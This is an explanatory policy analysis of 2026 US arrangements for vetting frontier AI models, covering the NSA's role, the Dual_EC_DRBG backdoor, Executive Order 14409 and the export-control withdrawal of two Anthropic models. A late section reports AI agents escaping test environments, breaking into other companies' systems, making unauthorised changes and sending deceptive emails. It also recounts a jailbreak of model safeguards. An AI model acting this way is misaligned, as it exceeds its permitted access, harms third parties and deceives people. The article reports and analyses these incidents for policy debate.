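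Secrecy also tends to spread. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but wants civilian agencies to stay involved. Once the important information is classified, Leicht argues, intelligence agencies can keep claiming that only they have the insight to act on it, and nobody outside can check. Leicht also expects that an agency that sees every model first will be tempted to drag out an evaluation when something worries it, without formally blocking the release. According to VandeHei, the NSA already slows unreleased models occasionally, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei could not establish why the administration keeps this quiet.

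### The offensive mission

The NSA needs unpatched software flaws to break into foreign computers, and a tester running a strong model on Windows may find dozens of them. A civilian tester would report them all to Microsoft, but the NSA has a reason to withhold some. The officials who described the agency's Microsoft tests to Bloomberg did not say which bugs Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew of them.

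An intelligence agency's decision to keep a software flaw secret has contributed to harm before. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The agency warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. EternalBlue was published in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch, disrupting hospitals across England.

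Officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose each flaw or keep it secret under a charter that the White House published in 2017, although the NSA runs the secretariat. The NSA sometimes discloses very valuable flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious error in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and let Microsoft publicly credit the agency.

The encryption episode is also mixed evidence. The NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected, even though a codebreaking agency might want a weakness in encryption to stay unknown. But by then the private discussions had been going on since the summer. Some of that delay was surely prudent, since an early announcement could have alerted attackers to the problem. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, was due to the agency's interest in reading other people's messages.

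A rule could remove much of this conflict by requiring whoever tests a commercial model to report any software flaw the test turns up to the software's maker within a fixed time. The NSA would lose some potential tools, and it would presumably argue that China's agencies follow no such rule.

### A narrow remit, and the trust of foreigners

Biological weapons and loss of control lie outside the NSA's main expertise. A centre under ODNI would have been better equipped to test for these risks than the NSA alone, because it could have drawn on the Energy Department's intelligence office, which is part of the intelligence community and has links to the nuclear weapons laboratories. But spy agencies have no special insight into why an AI agent ignores its instructions. The simplest solution is to give the NSA the cyber tests and leave the rest to others.

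Foreign trust is harder to win. Daniel Remler writes in the CNAS commentary that the NSA has the technical capacity, but that putting an intelligence agency at the centre of these decisions may send the wrong message to allies thinking of adopting American technology. A German hospital might wonder what the NSA did with a model during the weeks it had sole access. American companies have lost business over such suspicion before. In 2014, after the disclosures about NSA surveillance, the German government ended a contract with the telecoms company Verizon.

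Allies also worry about being left out. Vivek Chilukuri notes in the same commentary that Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, received access to Mythos only in the week of the June order. A spy agency can still earn some trust as a defender. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the public and businesses, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and many companies follow its advice. It helps that the centre publishes so much.

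### The fight over civilian computers, 1984–1989

Washington has had a version of this argument before, over who should set security standards for the government's civilian computers.

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). It made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computer systems, including systems that held unclassified but sensitive information. The director could review and approve security standards for them. The reasoning, which resembled the case for the 2026 centre, was that foreign spies were exploiting civilian systems and the NSA understood the threat best.

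In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy that broadened the term "sensitive" information to cover economic, financial, agricultural and other subjects well beyond defence. Officials, some from intelligence agencies, had also visited commercial database companies to ask about foreign customers who might be assembling secrets from public records. Librarians, businesses and members of Congress objected, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

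Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which President Reagan signed in January 1988. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST later that year, responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems. The NSA kept responsibility for classified and military systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate". The House committee that examined the bill had doubted that the Defense Department could balance its habit of restricting information against the public's interest in sharing it.

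The law moved the authority to NIST, which had a small computer security staff, but left the experts at the NSA, which had a very large one. In March 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together. It set up a technical working group, with three members from each agency, to review security techniques for civilian systems before NIST made them public. If the group could not agree, the dispute went to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and then to the President if necessary. NIST could not act on the matter until it was resolved.

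The Act left NIST free to reject the NSA's advice, but the memorandum let three NSA employees block a civilian standard by continuing to disagree. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that May that the memorandum risked undermining the responsibilities the Act had given NIST. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached much the same conclusion in 1994.

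The effects were visible in 1991, when NIST proposed a federal standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The NSA had designed the algorithm. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, revealed this by pressing for government records. Critics thought the proposed keys were too short, and NIST later allowed longer ones.

### The random-number standard

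Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't predict. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, had come from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which one can multiply a point by a whole number but can't feasibly work backwards to find the number. The generator holds a secret number s, its state. At each step it computes a new state t and then an output:

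t = x(sP)

output = x(tQ), without its first 16 bits

Here x( ) means the first coordinate of a point. The next state will be x(tP), and anyone who learns it can predict everything that follows.

Now suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, and so recovers the point tQ among a manageable number of candidates. Multiplying by d gives

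d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP

and the first coordinate of tP is the next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right. Nobody can feasibly work out d from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have chosen d first and kept it. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out this possibility at a conference in August 2007. They did not say that anyone held d. NIST left the method in the standard for another six years. Citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had taken control of writing this one. Within days, NIST advised against using the method, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its recommendations.

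In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never confirmed a back door, though its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method once researchers showed the danger.

Someone outside the United States also gained control of the back door, if it was one. The network equipment maker Juniper had used the method with its own value of Q. In 2012, intruders changed that value in Juniper's software, which would have let them read customers' protected traffic. Juniper disclosed the breach only in 2015.

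In an earlier case, by contrast, the NSA helped to vet the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher IBM designed in the 1970s. The agency's secret knowledge strengthened the cipher against an attack that academic researchers published only around 1990. IBM had known of the attack but kept quiet after talking to the NSA. But the agency also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. This advice left the cipher weaker, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key in under three days.

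### How far the precedent reaches

This history is a good reason not to give the final say to an agency that benefits from other people's weak security. It shows even more clearly that a civilian agency can lose its authority if it lacks its own experts. Congress put NIST in charge, but within about a year NIST had signed away much of that authority because it needed the NSA's experts. An outside panel that reviewed NIST's cryptography work in 2014 told it to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. CAISI's small staff puts it in a similar position.

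AI models differ from encryption standards in ways that help the NSA's case. The agency wrote Dual_EC_DRBG itself, but private companies write the models, and an evaluator has fewer chances to plant a weakness in someone else's product. Companies have also gained expertise. The NSA was far ahead of almost everyone in cryptography in 1984, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic used their own models to find weaknesses in widely used encryption and reported them to the government. Companies with that expertise could notice a bad evaluation if the government let them see it.

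Other differences make secrecy more worrying. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method, but outsiders cannot examine a classified benchmark. NIST then took seven years to withdraw the standard. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a slow correction would come long after the model was obsolete.

The 1987 Act covered only the government's own computers, so Congress could tell federal agencies whose standards to follow. Frontier models are private products with customers all over the world. Moving their evaluation from the NSA to NIST, or back, would not settle whether developers have to cooperate.

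### Joint testing

Most outside critics want the NSA to be involved but not in charge, and Budd and Himes both wanted Commerce to share the work. One workable arrangement would return to the split in President Biden's 2024 memorandum, with the NSA running the classified tests and CAISI dealing with the developer and writing the report.

Britain offers some evidence that intelligence agencies can get access to models through a civilian body. In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through the civilian AI Security Institute, according to Axios. Axios also reported that in the United States that month, the NSA had the model but CISA did not.

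The 1989 memorandum was also a joint arrangement, so the terms of a new one matter. CAISI would need the right to reach its own conclusion when it disagrees with the NSA, and a deadline after which it could go ahead without the NSA's consent. It would also need enough staff with security clearances to read the classified evidence, since otherwise it would be endorsing findings it could not check. The NSA could still ask to keep a dangerous detail out of a public report, but it should have to give CAISI a reason for each omission.

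A civilian lead would still face a problem if the NSA said that a model threatened a classified system but refused to explain how. It would have to accept the warning on trust or release a report that may be wrong. Staff with security clearances would make such cases rarer, but they wouldn't give CAISI the standing to overrule an agency many times its size. In the encryption scare, the developers told both CAISI and the NSA, but the NSA issued the public warning.

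## The June 2026 executive order: Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ending the spring's argument between the Commerce Department and the security agencies over which should lead. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of a new programme for testing models before release. The Commerce Department, which had the testing centre and the agreements with developers, received only a consultative role.

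### From 90 days to 30

The President came close to signing a different version in May. That draft would have let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with outside partners. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Michelle Nie writes in the CNAS commentary that the President withdrew the draft at the last minute, after leading AI companies had reviewed it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had reportedly warned that burdensome rules would slow the country in its race with China.

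Nie infers that the 90-day window was probably one of the points in dispute. That seems likely, because a 90-day wait could use up much of a model's time at the frontier. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

BGR also found that the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult, so Commerce gained even its small role late in the process.

### How the order divides the work

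The first half of the order is about defending computers against AI-assisted attacks. CISA must issue directives to civilian federal agencies and help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better security tools, which can include the powerful models themselves. In the CNAS commentary, Vivek Chilukuri doubts that early access will help these operators much, since many have barely caught up with the security practices of a decade ago. CISA may struggle to do the work for them because it has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025.

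The Treasury, which had been dealing with banks' worries about Claude Mythos Preview since April, must set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Without one, if ten companies scan the same piece of free software with a strong model, the volunteers who maintain it could receive ten reports of the same flaw, along with many reports of flaws that aren't real. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws exist and decide which patches are most urgent. Companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

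The second half deals with frontier models. The table follows the text in the Federal Register.

| Task | Who must do it | Whom they must consult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber defence of civilian federal agencies; tools for small operators | CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
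| Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, Commerce through NIST |
| Determining what counts as a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science and technology adviser, director of CISA, other Defense Department officials |
| Voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the benchmark |

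The order doesn't mention CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, among others, and CAISI's staff can contribute through the director of NIST, who speaks for the Secretary. They can't contribute this way when the NSA's director makes the determination, because Commerce isn't on the list of those consulted. The Treasury isn't on that list either, although it jointly leads everything around that decision. In the CNAS commentary, Daniel Remler calls the arrangement a "three-headed hydra" and says it is a mystery why CAISI is not at least a co-lead.

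One sentence in the order is loosely worded. It directs the three agencies to build the benchmark and determine the threshold for covered models, then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Read strictly, this lets the director choose the threshold. Many commentators think it also lets the director decide whether each model is covered. The difference may matter little in practice, since whoever sets the threshold largely decides which models cross it.

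Careful readers of the order disagree about which agency is in charge. The Congressional Research Service says the NSA leads on the benchmark and the Treasury leads on a framework for companies to disclose their models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) describes a group led by the NSA. The order lists the Treasury first but gives it no power over the NSA or CISA. If the three agencies disagree about anything except the determination, someone in the White House will have to settle it. Remler wants the Chief of Staff to do it.

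Three days after the order, the President signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a companion to the order. The NSA is therefore supposed to both evaluate new models and help put them to use, which adds to the conflict of interest it already has over software flaws.

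### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It wants to give the model to a few security firms on 1 October and to the public some weeks later.

The company first asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. It can't determine this itself because the benchmark is classified. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could mean a full report or just a yes or no. The company may ask while the model is still under development, so it could ask as early as the spring.

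If the answer is yes, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. In this example, access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. Under the order, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, which may come much later.

Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The requirements on use matter a good deal to the developer, because the order leaves to later agreements whether the NSA may use the model for its own operations or only test it.

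During this period the company and the government also choose the trusted partners. Giving these partners early access is sensible because the people who run power grids and payment systems get time to find flaws in them before attackers can use the same model. But being chosen is valuable, and the order sets no criteria for it. De Mooy counted about 100 approved organisations by early August, with no published rules for joining them. Allied governments don't know whether they qualify.

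The process in the order ends on 1 October, when the security firms get the model. The order has no clause on public release, on what should follow a bad test result, or on what happens if the government wants more time. On the text alone, the company could have skipped the whole process, and having gone through it, could still release the model to everyone the next day over the NSA's objections.

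OpenAI was in a similar position in June, before the framework existed, but had less freedom than the imaginary company. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that OpenAI planned a limited rollout of its GPT-5.6 model. The next day, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited release.

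The day before the Axios report, Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department holds the CAISI agreements and controls exports. Companies that want to release a product will talk to any agency that can help or hurt them, and in June that included Commerce.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete and had met its 1 August deadline. Officials went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not publish it and said they had no plan to. Outsiders know about it mostly through accounts from people whom officials briefed, the first of which appeared in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

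By these accounts, a covered frontier model has closed weights, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The order, by contrast, bases the designation on cyber capabilities alone. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, or it could be a loose description of the same cyber test.

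Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes technical sense because developers keep training and adjusting a model until late in the process, so a test of an early version may miss abilities that the finished one has. The drawback is that testers would find any serious problem after the company has already scheduled its launch.

During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who used them. These measures protect the developer as well as the public, since a government store of unreleased models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

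Under the reported framework, "various administration officials" would carry out the review, with no single office or agency in charge. The order had at least named three leaders. Under the framework, a senator who wanted to know why a model had been held up for a month would not know which official to ask.

Open-weight models are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy, and Axios' sources said nothing in the framework should be read as restricting such models once they are released. The exemption makes little difference to oversight of Chinese developers, who were never likely to give the NSA an unreleased model. CAISI can download their models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2.

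The exemption makes less sense for an American open-weight model. If testers find a problem in a closed model after release, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models. The best defence of the exemption is that open models still trail the top closed ones, but CAISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2 showed that the lag can be short.

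Developers of open models aren't sure whether the exemption helps them. They escape the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models whose developers can claim government approval, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Smaller companies complain that they haven't seen the rules, which officials would not publish. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Semafor also reported that officials were planning a public event later in August to promote the framework.

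On 9 September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the President to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sums up their argument that secrecy favours the largest companies because they know the rules and their competitors don't. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed the questions it left unanswered in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the framework had been published.

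A Semafor columnist agreed that the secrecy did not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods. But the columnist guessed that the government had little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is about as young as aviation was in the 1920s. This is believable, but it is also a reason to publish the methods, since an unfinished method improves faster when outsiders can point out its mistakes.

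### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system exists anyway. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two strongest models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for permission to launch it widely. Conner thinks these steps together created a licensing regime, though none did so alone, because every developer now knows what may happen to a company that refuses the government's requests.

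Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, makes the same charge from the right. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden years. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm advising companies on the order, calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates. Caleb Withers writes in the CNAS commentary that, given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, developers will keep in mind the other ways the government can reward or punish them.

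The export controls probably didn't contradict the order legally, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. The order says that one section should not be read as authorising licensing, but it doesn't forbid licensing. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the power from a 2018 statute that Commerce used. A company that took the clause about licensing as a promise that nobody would block its models had misread it, though officials did little to discourage that reading.

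The evidence about OpenAI is also more mixed than Conner's account suggests. A source told Axios that the company was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline, so it can't have begun cooperating out of fear of the same treatment. That fear may well be why OpenAI accepted a limited launch that its chief executive plainly disliked.

The administration defends its approach by saying it prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. The Vice President made this case on 29 September at the launch of a later order and an accord with the industry, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. It is reasonable to want flexibility because, as James Sanders explains in the CNAS commentary, a fixed threshold captures more and more models as the field improves, until officials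 are reviewing ordinary products. A threshold that rises over time keeps the focus on the most advanced models, and officials can move it quickly if they don't have to write a new regulation each time. The twelve-day delay was also short, and a formal licensing agency might have taken much longer.

Flexibility doesn't require secrecy, however. Under export controls, which De Mooy uses as a comparison, the government for decades published unclassified limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, but kept its methods of assessment classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing a rough screen and keeping the detailed tests secret.

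The usual proposal is to screen models by the amount of computation used to train them. The earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations, a company can reach it with 5 × 10²⁵ and stay under the American threshold. Further training after the main run can also add new skills with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore wants to use computation only to choose which models to test for dangerous capabilities.

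The order alone does not create licensing in the legal sense, because it does not let the government refuse an AI developer permission to release a model or punish it for releasing one without permission. But since June the government has shown that it can delay a launch by asking and can take a model off the market under another law. For a large American company with government contracts, foreign customers and more models on the way, this is close enough to licensing to change its behaviour.

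Developers don't get the published standards, deadline and right of appeal that normally come with a licensing system. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he wants Congress to grant the power openly and limit it with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. He fears favouritism, and imagines an administration secretly giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democrats before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a secret list would prevent outsiders from checking.

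Chilukuri makes the opposite criticism in the CNAS commentary. He argues that a voluntary scheme leaves national security to the goodwill of a few companies, which he thinks can't last. Both criticisms can be correct, because the arrangement is strong only against companies that depend on Washington.

### Disputed designations and other dangers

The order provides no way to resolve a disagreement between the developer and the NSA about whether a model is covered. It also contains the standard clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A company could still sue over a specific action, such as an export control, but probably not over the designation.

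A model that the NSA has labelled dangerous would be hard to launch, even though the designation carries no penalty and the developer can withdraw from the review. De Mooy proposes giving the developer a written explanation, with only narrow redactions for secrecy, and the right to appeal to a different government authority. Under the proposal, the review would have to end in one of a few defined outcomes, from unconditional release to a restriction under a named law. If the review missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

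That last rule would stop officials from delaying a model by doing nothing. It would also allow a model to be released before testing was finished because the testers were busy. The Congressional Research Service already lists the length of the review as a possible weakness, since 30 days may be too short to find every risk. A government that wanted De Mooy's rule would need enough testers to meet the deadline.

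The order leaves a second gap because it covers only cyber capabilities, a much narrower scope than that of President Biden's 2024 memorandum. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for such risks under its own agreements, but its results don't count toward any designation, and officials would have no agreed procedure for responding to a bad result.

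### The agent incidents and models in internal use

Long before developers sell a new model, they use it internally to write code, run experiments and test other systems. The day after the signing, Sanders pointed out that the order covers only models a company plans to release. He worried that this might encourage developers to keep more of their strongest models in-house.

Within two months the omission looked much more serious. The agents whose escape OpenAI disclosed in July had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased model was involved. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, about a month before the President signed the order. The public didn't hear of it until about a month after the signing.

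Anthropic then disclosed that its testing had also led to a breach of outside systems. In early August Meta became the third large developer to report such a breach, saying that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the contractor that ran Meta's test, said that a configuration error had given the model internet access, and that Anthropic's incident was of the same type. Irregular stressed that Meta's model had not escaped a sealed environment. That is a fair distinction for designing safer tests, but the model still broke into another company's systems.

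Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July, including sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and Nolan reports that it is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Whichever American agency leads testing will face the same danger, and the stakes would be higher on a network near classified systems.

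The framework might limit internal use during the 30-day review. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" in that period. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, so a company would have to stop using its best model for a month. The phrase could also refer to government employees. Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would apply only during the review, when the company might already have been using the model for months.

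The framework therefore probably wouldn't have caught the OpenAI incident. The agents were operating during the company's own testing, and officials now encourage developers to wait until a model is nearly ready before submitting it. The order allows a developer to ask earlier, about a model "under development", but doesn't require it to. The threshold also applies to one model at a time, whereas OpenAI's incident involved several agents working together. De Mooy argues that a review should examine such systems as a whole, including the tools and data they can access.

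*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" after the incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the administration to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers be required to disclose how they use AI to build new models. Disclosure wouldn't have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but officials could have learned from it in May that OpenAI was using a strong unreleased model internally, while they were still drafting an order about release dates.

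## The forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after the President signed the executive order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, export controls took both off the market. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

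Officials had time to object before the launch. In the preceding weeks, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

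### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way round its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

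Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. A person familiar with its discussions said the administration had asked for feedback on the model (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*). At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

| Friday 12 June, Eastern Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
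| Morning | Bessent (remotely), National Cyber Director Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others discuss the model | Cai and Haslett |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Cai and Haslett |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" | Axios |
| Afternoon | Amodei joins three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Cai and Haslett |
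| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter | Anthropic |
| By 10 pm | Both models are offline | Herrera and Nolan |

The two sides disagree about what happened that morning. Administration officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and used export controls as a last resort. People close to Anthropic said the 90-minute deadline came without any earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat. On the calls, Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards, not a way to remove them altogether. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). President Trump approved the restrictions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*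 (2026).

### How an export control stops a release

American regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. Without the rule, a company that couldn't send a chip design to Beijing could show it to a visiting Chinese engineer in California instead.

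Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The requirement covered access by a customer in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It also covered indirect use, such as when a company's sales software sends a request to Fable 5 for an employee abroad. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so it cut off access for everyone.

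Lutnick could act within an afternoon because he used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. None had been nearly as broad as this one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that no interagency review took place.

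Lawyers disagree about whether using a model on somebody else's server is an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer, but the model's parameters stay on the server. In 2009 the bureau advised that selling remote computing power was not an export. The letter named the models themselves, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The department might have had a stronger case if it had instead restricted particular outputs, such as code with military uses.

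According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 export control statute that deals with emerging technologies. The second was a power over technology that could reach a foreign military or intelligence agency (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging technologies section (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

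*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The statute exempts most export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic could not have counted on a quick ruling.

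Export control is fast and needs no new law, but it is a crude means of oversight. The rule lets the department require and refuse licences but contains no test of whether a model is safe. The department can do little about an American open-weight model after release, because the regulations generally don't cover published software.

### Who checked Amazon's finding

Amazon's testing of the bypass is the only testing before the order that has been described publicly in detail. A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the NSA about the findings and felt it had "proof". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), relaying the same reporting, describes the jailbreak as "verified" by the agency. NSA staff may have reproduced the result on the model, or they may only have read Amazon's report and found it believable.

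The NSA was also pressing for emergency export controls before it saw the report, and even before Fable 5 came out, according to *The Washington Post*. Anthropic had widened access to the earlier Mythos model, and one of the new users was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. The NSA's prior position is a good reason to have someone else assess the evidence as well, though an agency that already wants a restriction can still judge it honestly.

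CAISI, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, was the obvious body to ask. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for assessments. It is unclear from his answer whether CAISI examined Amazon's claim before 12 June.

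Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether its researchers already held this view on 12 June. If they did, Lutnick either didn't hear it or overruled it. If they reached it later, the government checked the safeguards after punishing the company for them.

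### The argument over the evidence

Anthropic objected first to the procedure. Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and the company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it said this action did not meet that standard. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to such jailbreaks.

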